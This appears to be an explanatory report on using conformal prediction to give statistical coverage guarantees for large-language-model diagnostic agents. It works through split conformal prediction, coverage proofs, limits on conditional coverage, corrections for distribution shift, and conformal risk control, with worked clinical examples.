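# Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Guarantees for Large Language Model Diagnostic Agents

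## Diagnostic agents and how conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of candidate answers. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The method works with almost any model because it needs only a score for each possible answer and a batch of past cases with known answers. Computer scientists developed it in the late 1990s for much smaller models than today's. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to large language models that diagnose patients, where the size of the set can determine whether an answer stands or the case goes to someone else. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. It also applies to many patients taken together rather than to each individual patient, so it is weaker than a patient or doctor might assume.

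### What a diagnostic agent does

A diagnostic agent is a language model, or a team of them, that gathers or reads patient information and proposes diagnoses. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of such systems, gives full credit for diagnostic reasoning only to agents that collect new data, choose and order tests, interpret the results, revise their hypotheses and return a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of diagnoses) with reasons. A system that classifies a case in a single step gets partial credit.

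At least one of these agents, Google's AMIE, has talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with urgent-care appointments in Boston chatted by text with AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AMIE takes the patient's history while updating a summary, a working differential and a list of missing information, then presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Patients' charts eight weeks after the visits showed that AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three in 75%. These are good results, but a doctor cannot tell from them whether the next patient's list includes the right diagnosis. For that, the agent has to return some measure of confidence along with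 the diagnosis.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a measure with their agent, Decision2Care, in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. At each step, the agent returns a probability for every available option, whether tests or diagnoses, instead of writing free text. A fixed set of rules then turns the probabilities into actions. On 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases, it reached the recorded diagnosis 86.5% of the time. Bao and colleagues then sorted the cases from one run by confidence, kept the diagnoses at 0.70 or above and flagged the rest for a clinician. Of the 269 diagnoses they kept, 265 were right, and the flagged cases included 67 of the agent's 71 errors. In the other four errors, a single imaging report had raised the confidence from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85.

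This is already a useful safety device, even without conformal prediction. But the cut-off of 0.70 was chosen to keep about half the cases, not to meet an error rate set beforehand. With conformal prediction, the user chooses the error rate first, and the method then finds the cut-off.

### Problems with raw and stated probabilities

One difficulty with acting directly on an agent's confidence, such as a 95% probability of reflux, is that "the model's confidence" can mean several different numbers. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of getting a confidence figure out of a language model. Ten use the probabilities that the output layer assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes. Thirteen put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree. The other four have the model judge its own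 answer, usually by writing down a number, called a stated probability.

Ren and colleagues gave two models 583 cases in stages, from 1% of the patient's information up to all of it. They checked whether confidence rose with accuracy and whether it separated right diagnoses from wrong ones. No family of methods was consistently best. Some of the self-judging methods did better on two collections of doctor–patient dialogues but markedly worse on cases from licensing exams. Ren and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to specialised vocabulary and the uneven frequency of diseases, and partly to the fact that a diagnosis can fit everything the patient has mentioned so far and still be premature. In their example, a model diagnoses appendicitis at a confidence of 98 from stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, then switches to a urinary tract infection at 95 when it is told about watery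 diarrhoea.

Another difficulty is overconfidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked each model for an answer and its confidence. In a further test, they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information".

| Model | Correct answers | Mean stated confidence | Chose "insufficient information" when the right option was gone |
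|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% |

On the ordinary questions, the stated confidence of GPT-5, the newest of the five models, was close to its accuracy. The other models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 to 49 percentage points, and a warning in the prompt that clinical details might be missing made little difference. When the correct answer was removed from the options, even GPT-5 chose a wrong one about four times in five, though its average confidence fell to 69%. In the same test, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the internal probability its output layer gave the chosen letter averaged 28%, barely above the 25% for a random choice among four options.

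An average can also hide a local failure. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a medical model was slightly underconfident overall. In most conditions it was always right, with a mean confidence of 75% to 85%. The exception was a condition in which signs of Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression. The model was right in only four of those nine trials, but its mean confidence was 72.8%. Nine trials is a very small sample, but a doctor who trusted the model because of its overall record would have been misled in the cases where the diagnosis was hard.

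### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The usual remedy for bad probabilities is to calibrate them, and here the vocabulary causes trouble, because "calibrated" has two meanings in this literature.

In the older, more familiar sense, probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so 70% of the diagnoses a model gives with 70% confidence should be right. Tahermazandarani and colleagues write this condition as P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p, where ŷ is the model's answer, y the true answer and c the confidence. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, point to a line of research that adjusts a classifier's output to bring it closer to this ideal. They note that this improves the probabilities but does not produce sets of answers with a provable rate of containing the true one.

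In conformal prediction, calibration means running the finished model on held-out cases with known answers, called the calibration set, and using the results to set a threshold. The user gets this threshold and a statement of how often the resulting sets of diagnoses will contain the right one. Calibration does not change the model's probabilities. If the agent gave reflux a probability of 0.55 before calibration, it still does afterwards, and this does not establish whether 55% of such patients have reflux. A vendor who calls a diagnostic agent "conformally calibrated" is therefore making no claim about the accuracy of the percentages the agent displays.

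### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The standard version of the method is split conformal prediction, so named because it splits the labelled data into cases for training the model and cases for setting the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure in roughly this form:

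1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a candidate answer fits a case. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for that answer.
2. Take n calibration cases and compute the score of the true answer in each. The wrong answers play no part here.
3. Choose an error level α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right answer. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
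4. For a new case, score every candidate answer and keep each one whose score is at or below the threshold. The answers that remain form the prediction set.

These steps don't require access to the model's internals. *ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which builds a team of diagnostic agents around the procedure, takes the probabilities from the output layer where they are available. For closed models, it approximates them, for example by querying the model repeatedly. The procedure also needs a list of candidate answers, and a diagnosis missing from that list can never enter the prediction set.

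Suppose a clinic has 19 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and wants an error level of 0.10. It scores each case by subtracting the probability the agent gave to the confirmed diagnosis from one. The sorted scores (invented for this example) are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.91. The threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.78, because (19+1) × 0.90 = 18. The prediction set for a new case therefore includes every diagnosis to which the agent gives a probability of at least 0.22.

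A patient arrives with chest pain. The agent returns reflux at 0.55, acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart) at 0.27, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) at 0.12 and chest-wall pain at 0.06. The nonconformity scores are 0.45, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.94. The first two are at or below 0.78, so the prediction set is reflux and acute coronary syndrome.

The error level matters a great deal, as the same patient and the same 19 cases show:

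| Error level α | Position of the threshold | Threshold | Lowest probability that stays | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16th | 0.66 | 0.34 | Reflux |
| 0.10 | 18th | 0.78 | 0.22 | Reflux, acute coronary syndrome |
| 0.05 | 19th | 0.91 | 0.09 | Reflux, acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism |

At α = 0.20 the set contains only one answer, making it a singleton, and many systems act on a singleton. Heart attack is excluded because someone chose a looser error level. At α = 0.01 the threshold would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) gives the convention that the threshold is then infinite, so every answer stays in the set. At an error level of 1%, the method needs at least 99 calibration cases before it can exclude any answer. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 in their introductory example.

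The theorem then guarantees that the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1−α. This probability is called coverage, and here it is marginal, meaning averaged over all cases. The theorem requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. The next section covers the proof and its limits.

The example also helps separate the two meanings of "calibrated". Taking the square root of every probability the agent returns, in both the calibration cases and the new one, raises reflux from 0.55 to 0.74, acute coronary syndrome from 0.27 to 0.52 and pulmonary embolism from 0.12 to 0.35. These are no longer valid probabilities, since they add up to more than one. But the cut-off also rises, from 0.22 to 0.47, so the set is still reflux and acute coronary syndrome. With this score, only the order of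 the numbers matters. Consistent exaggeration therefore doesn't change the sets, while a model whose confidence has little to do with being right produces large ones. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of scores that are pure noise. The coverage still holds, but the sets are useless because they are random samples of the possible answers, large enough to include the true one at the chosen rate.

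### The cumulative score

One minus the probability is the simplest score, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that it gives the smallest sets on average. Romano and colleagues trace its weakness to the single cut-off, which applies both to easy cases, where one answer has a probability near one, and to hard cases, where the probability is spread thinly over many answers. If the agent returns six diagnoses for a patient at 0.21, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.11, none reaches the cut-off of 0.22, so the set is empty even though the agent is about as uncertain as it can be.

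Romano and colleagues proposed a method called adaptive prediction sets, which uses a different score. It ranks the answers from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities from the top of the list through the answer being scored. For the chest-pain patient, the cumulative scores are 0.55 for reflux, 0.82 for acute coronary syndrome, 0.94 for pulmonary embolism and 1.00 for chest-wall pain. The remaining steps are the same, but the clinic has to recompute the threshold from the cumulative scores of its calibration cases because the old threshold of 0.78 was based on the previous score.

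Angelopoulos and Bates add answers from most to least probable until the running total passes the threshold. They include the answer that carries the total past it, so the set is never empty. If the new threshold is 0.90, the chest-pain patient gets a set of three, which again includes pulmonary embolism. The patient whose probability is spread thinly across six diagnoses gets all six, because the first five add up to only 0.89, and this long list conveys the uncertainty much better than an empty set would.

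Romano and colleagues compared the two scores on simulated data with ten classes and a target of 90%. They measured coverage both on average and in the worst-served part of the data. In that part, the single cut-off fell clearly short of 90%, even with the true probabilities. The cumulative score reached the target with the true probabilities and came close with estimated ones, though its sets were slightly larger. Both scores have the same average guarantee, but they differ in which patients get long lists and which patients' correct diagnoses are left out, and this difference matters for a diagnostic agent.

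### Origins

The idea dates from 1998, when Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, in *Learning by Transduction*, set out to attach a measure of confidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine. These classifiers separate two classes with a boundary determined by a few critical examples. They predicted well, but nobody had a practical way to tell how far to trust a particular prediction. Gammerman and colleagues gave the new example each of the two possible labels in turn, refitted the classifier each time and measured how strange the whole set of examples looked. They explained the remaining doubt by comparing it to a lottery, in which a prediction with an "incertitude" of 0.05 is as likely to be wrong as a £1 ticket is to win £20 in a fair draw.

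In their first experiment, on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, the new algorithm made five mistakes in 100 digits, while the ordinary machine made one. So they kept the ordinary machine's predictions and attached their own confidence measure to them. Work on diagnostic agents still divides the task this way, with one component making the prediction and another measuring its uncertainty.

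Refitting a large language model for every possible label of every new case is infeasible. Split conformal prediction avoids this by leaving the model unchanged and running it once on each calibration case. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the method to Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou and Vovk in 2002. They also record that Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. The book came out in 2005 and became the standard account of the theory.

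### Three uses in diagnosis

Researchers put prediction sets to work in diagnosis in three ways, and each leans on the guarantee differently.

The most direct way to use a prediction set is to show it to a person. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that a good set is no larger than necessary, since listing every possible answer would trivially achieve the coverage, and that it grows when the model is less certain. If sets usually contain one or two diagnoses, a doctor who sees nine can tell that the model is less certain than usual. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that uncertainty estimates can help doctors and patients decide together, but warns clinics against relying too heavily on the theory, partly because one common argument for it assumes frequent recalibration on new cases.

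The prediction set can also determine the next step without human review. Zhao and colleagues' system returns a diagnosis directly if it is the only one in the set (a singleton), and escalates the case to a team of specialist agents if the set is larger. Escalating only the larger sets saves time, because a consultation among several agents can take about fifty times as long as a single model's answer. This use requires more of the method than showing the set to a person does, because the system relies on singletons being correct, while the theorem guarantees coverage only across sets of all sizes taken together.

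Finally, an agent in the middle of a consultation can use prediction sets to choose its next question. Conformal Information Pursuit estimates the remaining uncertainty from these sets and ranks the possible questions by it. *MedClarify* (2026) also asks follow-up questions, but it uses stated confidence scores rather than conformal prediction and needs only a sensible ranking of the candidate diagnoses. In *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to making uncertainty reduction the goal. In their example, which is close to the chest-pain patient above, a question that strengthens the case for reflux makes the agent more certain but may leave open whether acute coronary syndrome belongs on the list. Their planner therefore scores each stopping point by the expected harm, with extra weight on severe diseases left out, and uses a conformal correction to guard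 against underestimating that harm. Ordinary coverage has no such weights, so missing a heart attack counts the same as missing a strained muscle.

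## What the coverage theorem proves and what it leaves out

The coverage theorem fits on one line. Let C be the prediction set for a new case and Y the true diagnosis. If the new case and the n calibration cases are exchangeable, and nobody has tuned the model on any of them, then

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the coverage theorem for any score function, any distribution of patients and any number of calibration cases. The probability in the theorem is an average over both the new patient who arrives and the past patients who happened to be in the calibration set. Both averages affect how useful the theorem is in practice, because a clinic has only one calibration set and each patient cares only about their own case.

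### The proof by ranks

The proof is mostly counting. The clinic in the earlier example had 19 past patients, and the new patient makes 20. Each has a score for their true diagnosis, although the clinic doesn't yet know the new patient's score.

1. The prediction set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis has a score at or below the threshold. This is just the rule for entering the set.
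2. The same fixed model scores all 20 patients. If the patients are exchangeable, their scores are too.
3. Suppose no two scores are equal. The new patient's score is then equally likely to be the lowest of the 20, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Each rank has a probability of 1/20.
4. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 past scores. The new score is at or below it exactly when it has one of the ranks 1 to 18 among all 20, and the probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

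Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ be the threshold's position in the sorted scores. Without ties, coverage is exactly k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). The formula uses n+1 because the new patient is ranked along with the n past cases. With ten past cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth smallest score, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Using n instead of n+1 would select the ninth smallest score and give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

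Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so they tend to make the prediction sets somewhat larger than the target requires. Ties are likely when a system has to estimate a closed model's probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, since ten repetitions allow only eleven different scores.

The same ranking gives each candidate diagnosis a p-value, which is another way to read a prediction set. Angelopoulos and colleagues define it as

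p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the score of y) / (n + 1),

and show that the prediction set consists of every answer whose p-value is greater than α. For the chest-pain patient, the p-values are 0.40 for reflux, 0.15 for acute coronary syndrome, 0.10 for pulmonary embolism and 0.05 for chest-wall pain. At α = 0.10 the first two stay. The 0.15 is not the probability of a blocked coronary artery, which the agent put at 0.27. It means that if acute coronary syndrome is the true diagnosis, the patient fits it about as badly as the worst-fitting 15% of patients fit theirs.

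The proof fails at the second step if someone uses the calibration cases to improve the system. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain why the coverage guarantee no longer holds after they choose whichever of two models makes smaller errors on the calibration set. The same problem arises when a team tries several prompts on its calibration cases and keeps the best one. That prompt may fit those cases unusually well, which makes their scores too low and the threshold too strict for new patients. The team can avoid this by comparing prompts on other cases.

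### Coverage with a poor model

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate, so even random scores achieve the target coverage. With a list of 50 diseases and a 90% target, random scores would produce sets of about 45 diseases on average. An accurate agent gives the true diagnosis a low score in nearly all the calibration cases, so the threshold is strict and few other diseases pass it.

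*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) therefore describes the method as a way to use a prediction model that already works well, not as a new approach to prediction itself. Likewise, if a developer reports that a diagnostic agent reached 90% coverage at a 90% target, this mostly confirms that the test cases resembled the calibration cases and that the code was correct. The size of the prediction sets shows how far the agent can narrow down the diagnosis.

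The theorem does not limit the size of the prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage can't exceed the target by much when ties are rare, so the sets are no larger than the chosen score function requires. But a different score function for the same model may achieve the same coverage with much smaller sets. The researchers call the choice of score function the most important decision in applying the method.

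### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

A clinic will usually calibrate once and use the same threshold for many patients. The threshold's coverage, meaning the share of future patients whose prediction set contains the right diagnosis, depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration set. If unusually many of them were easy, the threshold will be too strict until someone recalibrates.

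There is an exact formula for this variation. If the cases are independent draws from one population (a stronger assumption than exchangeability) and have no tied scores, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. To see why, replace each calibration score with its percentile among the scores of the whole population. The percentiles of n random patients are n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The clinic's coverage is the k-th smallest of them, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers has this Beta distribution. For a 90% target it works out as follows:

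| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 36 | 91.9% | 4.4 points | 8% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.1% |

Average coverage with 36 cases is above 90% because k has to be a whole number, here 34, and 34/37 is 91.9%. The theorem holds for the clinic with 19 cases, but its threshold has a one in five chance of covering fewer than 85% of its patients. The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

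Angelopoulos and colleagues show how a clinic can choose a stricter error level so that coverage for the one calibration set it uses reaches the target with a chosen probability. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the usual threshold is the 91st smallest score, and there is a 45% chance that true coverage is below 90%. Using the 95th smallest score instead lowers that chance to about 6% but makes the prediction sets larger.

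Even with a perfect threshold, many prediction sets will miss the right diagnosis. If coverage is exactly 90% and a doctor sees 20 patients in a day, the chance that all 20 sets contain the right diagnosis is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients, and adding calibration cases doesn't change that. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, giving each a range with 95% marginal coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is far enough above 95% to compensate.

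In diagnosis, coverage is often lowest for patients with a rare disease. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients with a certain complaint have a common disease and 10% have a rare one. The agent was trained on few examples of the rare disease and gives it low probabilities. Its prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 96% of the patients with the common disease and 36% of those with the rare one. Average coverage is 0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 36% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee even though the prediction sets omit the right diagnosis for 64% of the patients with the rare disease.

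Because coverage differs between the two diseases, the average also depends on how common each one is. If an outbreak or a new referral arrangement raises the rare disease to 30% of cases, average coverage falls to 0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 36% = 78%, even though the agent recognises each disease as well as before. The guarantee no longer applies because the new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

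### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

The ideal guarantee would be conditional on everything known about the patient, so that among people with exactly the same age, history and symptoms, 90% would get a set containing their diagnosis. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, with proving that no useful method can give this guarantee without assumptions about how patients and outcomes are distributed. The result applies to any method, conformal or otherwise, when patient descriptions vary continuously, so that no exact description repeats.

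Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by taking any description x and any diagnosis y, even an absurd pair such as a teenager with a sprained ankle and Parkinson's disease. They then imagine a second world, identical to the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, a patient has exactly description x and diagnosis y. Everyone with description x in that world has y, so a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every description must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. The probability that n calibration cases from the second world include such a patient is at most nε. Data from the two worlds are therefore nearly indistinguishable, and the method must include y almost as often in the real one. Letting ε shrink to zero removes the "almost". Since x and y were arbitrary, every diagnosis must be in every patient's set at least 90% of the time.

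This is no better than ignoring the patient and randomly returning the complete list of diseases 90% of the time and an empty list otherwise. Written case histories are not strictly continuous, but with a few dozen details no two are the same, so the calibration set contains no exact match for a new case.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would avoid the problem. It requires 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. Running ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5% coverage achieves this trivially. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of patients, so even if they all fall within one group of 10%, that group's error rate is at most 5%. In general, the trivial method replaces the error level α with αδ, where δ is the minimum group size as a fraction of patients.

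Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method can do substantially better. They prove it for numerical outcomes such as blood pressure, and measure performance by the length of the predicted range. When every description is unique, some group defined by descriptions contains exactly the patients whose outcomes were surprising, so a guarantee for every group must also hold for the patients the method fails. The central lemma, as Angelopoulos and colleagues state it, also applies to categories such as diagnoses. With a target of 99.5%, the method needs at least 199 calibration cases before it can exclude a single disease, and its sets are usually far larger than at 95%.

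### Thresholds for groups and for diseases

The impossibility results concern guarantees for all conceivable groups. A clinic can still guarantee coverage for each of a few groups that it names in advance, such as those defined by age band and sex. It sorts the calibration cases by group and computes a separate threshold from each group's scores. The rank argument then applies within each group. The clinic compares an older woman's score with those of other older women, and coverage in her group is at least 1−α.

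Calibrating each group separately takes more data, because each threshold depends only on that group's cases. At a 90% target, a group needs nine calibration cases before its threshold can exclude anything. It needs about 100 to keep the standard deviation of coverage near three percentage points, so ten groups need about 1,000 labelled cases. The clinic also has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores.

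Patients often belong to several overlapping groups. For these patients, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each large enough group that includes the patient, add a small safety margin and use the loosest threshold. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes would get the loosest of the thresholds for women, for people over 65 and for diabetics. The method is valid for any collection of groups, but the sets stay reasonably small only if the collection is simple relative to the number of calibration cases.

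Disease-wise thresholds work a little differently, because nobody knows the new patient's disease. The clinic calculates a threshold for each disease from past patients who had it, and each candidate diagnosis must pass the threshold for that disease. In the example of the common and the rare disease, coverage for the rare one rises from 36% to at least 90%, because the agent's low probabilities for it are now compared with the equally low probabilities for past patients who had it. The rare disease will also appear on the lists of many more patients who don't have it.

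Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a disease with fewer than about 1/α calibration cases is always in the set. This is a serious limitation for diagnosis, where most diseases are rare. Suppose an agent chooses among 200 diseases, and 60 of them have fewer than nine confirmed cases in the calibration set. At a 90% target, every patient's set contains at least those 60, even if the patient has an obvious broken wrist. Raising the target to 95% raises the minimum to 19 cases per disease. Group-wise and disease-wise thresholds are both forms of Mondrian conformal prediction, which allows any fixed division of the cases by patient, diagnosis or both.

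Localized calibration weights each past case by its similarity to the new patient instead of using fixed groups. For a 30-year-old with chest pain, the scores of other young adults with chest pain count most. Using the weighted threshold without further correction loses the ordinary coverage guarantee. The full procedure restores the guarantee with a second calibration step, which checks how the weighted comparison would have worked for each past case and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

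Localization still guarantees only marginal coverage. Coverage for similar patients will probably improve, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that proving this requires strong technical conditions. They also describe a randomized version that does have an explicit, approximate guarantee. Localization needs a sensible measure of similarity between patients and enough past cases that are similar. If the measure is too narrow, the threshold depends on a handful of cases, and if it is too broad, the method again treats everyone alike.

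### When exchangeability fails

All the guarantees so far hold only if new patients resemble the calibration cases, at least within their group. In medicine, they may not if a hospital buys a system calibrated elsewhere or the mix of diseases changes with the season. Doctors may also start ordering a new test or defining a disease differently, so that the same description leads to a different diagnosis. A threshold calibrated on exam questions has no guarantee for patients.

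The agent can also change while the patients stay the same. If a company updates the language model behind a diagnostic agent, the old threshold is based on scores the new model might not have produced. Running the new model on the calibration cases and recomputing the threshold fixes this. Similarly, if an agent that interviews patients was calibrated on complete written records, those cases are not exchangeable with consultations in which it has to decide on partial information.

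For a change in the mix of patients, there is a precise correction. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the descriptions of patients become more or less common but a given description still implies the same chances of each diagnosis. Each calibration case then gets a weight equal to the ratio

w(x) = frequency of description x among new patients / frequency of x among calibration patients.

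Suppose 80% of the calibration patients are under 65, while only 40% of the new hospital's patients are. A younger patient's score gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and an older patient's gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The new threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new patient's own weight, which replaces the "+1" in the ordinary formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when the frequencies are known, these weights restore coverage of at least 1−α at the new hospital.

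This correction needs descriptions of the new hospital's patients but not their diagnoses, which is a big practical advantage. However, it reduces the effective sample size. In a calibration set of 100 patients, the 20 older ones now carry 60% of the weight, so the effective sample size is only about 50 by the usual formula. If the first hospital never treated children, no weighting can produce a guarantee for them.

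In practice somebody has to estimate the ratios, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in the estimates. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, estimated them for conventional statistical models using records from US intensive-care units. They trained a classifier to tell one hospital's patients from another's and turned its output into weights. Across three prediction tasks, unweighted sets missed a 90% coverage target in 60% to 78% of the transfers between hospitals. Weighted sets missed it in 5% to 27%. For predicting death in intensive care, which has only two possible answers, weighting increased the average set size from 1.31 answers to 1.64, so most patients' sets contained both answers, which doesn't help a doctor much.

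Label shift is the reverse case, where diseases become more or less common but patients with a given disease look the same as before. The correction is the same, with weights that depend on the disease. In the example where the rare disease went from 10% to 30% of cases, each of its calibration scores would count three times and each score for the common disease about 0.78 times. The clinic needs to know the new frequencies to calculate these weights. It doesn't need them if it sets a separate threshold for each disease, because coverage of at least 90% for every disease means coverage of at least 90% for any mix.

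When conditions drift in an unknown way, no exact correction exists. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the cases that seem most trustworthy, such as recent ones. This brings coverage closer to the target but does not guarantee that coverage will reach it.

### Singletons and the error level

For a system that acts on singletons, it is tempting to conclude that at α = 0.10 they are right 90% of the time. But the errors can be concentrated among the singletons, as in this example of 1,000 cases:

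| Prediction set | Cases | Right diagnosis in the set | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 600 | 510 | 90 |
| Two or more | 400 | 390 | 10 |
| All sets | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but 90 of the 600 singletons, or 15%, are wrong. This is unsurprising because long lists include so many diagnoses that they nearly always contain the right one, so overall coverage can reach 90% even when coverage among the singletons is lower.

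The theorem does set an upper limit on the singletons' error rate. Wrong singletons are some of the misses, and misses make up at most α of all cases, so

P(wrong | singleton) = P(singleton and wrong) / P(singleton) ≤ α / P(singleton).

In the example, the limit is 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. If only 30% of cases were singletons, the limit would be 33%, and if 10% or fewer were, the guarantee would allow all of them to be wrong. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an agent that rarely gives a single diagnosis, even though the few it gives might look especially trustworthy. Those few may be very accurate, but that has to be measured, and researchers have measured it on exam questions.

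With only two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, it is possible to go further. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) starts from the fact that a set with both answers is always right and an empty set is always wrong. If the overall error rate is exactly α, the singletons' error rate must therefore be

(α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

If half the prediction sets are singletons, none are empty and α is 0.10, then 20% of the singletons are wrong, because every error is a wrong singleton. The formula is exact, but the paper notes that it is of limited practical use because nobody knows the shares of singletons and empty sets in advance. A clinic would have to estimate them from its own cases.

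*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) chooses a score function that balances a high share of singletons against a small average set size, while keeping marginal coverage. A higher share lowers the upper bound on the singletons' error rate, which is α divided by that share. This still doesn't guarantee that the singletons are accurate, and their actual error rate can rise if the added singletons come from harder cases.

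Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the broader problem as one of selection. A guarantee across all patients may not hold for those selected by a rule, such as having only one diagnosis in the prediction set. They therefore apply the same rule to the calibration cases and compute a new threshold from only the cases that pass. This is simplest when the rule uses a cut-off chosen beforehand, such as requiring exactly one diagnosis to have a probability above 22%. The new sets then have at least 90% coverage among the selected patients.

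The new sets may no longer be singletons, however. In the example above, they would have to contain the right diagnosis for about 540 of the 600 selected patients, and the original answers were right for only 510. Some patients who had a single diagnosis would therefore get a second, and a system that acts on singletons would have to send those cases for review.

### Conformal risk control

Coverage measures only whether the right answer is in the set, so every failure counts the same. This is a poor fit for tasks with several right answers. If a chest X-ray shows four abnormalities and an agent reports three, ordinary coverage counts the report as a failure, just as if the agent had found nothing.

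Conformal risk control replaces the miss with a loss, any number between 0 and 1 that says how bad the error is. For findings, a natural loss is the share that the agent missed, so three out of four gives 0.25. The user chooses the highest acceptable average loss, again called α. A setting λ determines how much the agent includes, with higher values giving longer lists. The loss must never go up when the list gets longer. Angelopoulos and colleagues write R̂(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration cases and choose

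λ̂ = the smallest λ for which R̂(λ) ≤ α − (1 − α)/n.

If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss for a new patient is then at most α. The small deduction of (1−α)/n serves the same purpose as the "+1" in the coverage theorem. The condition is equivalent to (n × R̂(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, which means that the average loss must be at most α even after adding the new patient to the calibration set with the worst possible loss, 1.

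Suppose a hospital has 99 X-rays with findings confirmed by radiologists and accepts an average of 10% missed findings. The agent gives each possible finding a probability and lists those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the list longer, so λ can be one minus the cut-off. The deduction is 0.90/99, or about 0.9 percentage points, and the average loss on the calibration cases must be at most 9.1%. With invented results:

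| Cut-off for listing a finding | Average share of findings missed | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.0% | No |
| 0.30 | 11.2% | No |
| 0.20 | 9.5% | No |
| 0.15 | 8.8% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 5.1% | Yes |

The hospital uses 0.15, which gives the shortest lists of any acceptable cut-off. A cut-off of 0.20 missed fewer than 10% of the findings on these 99 X-rays, but that could have been luck, which the deduction allows for.

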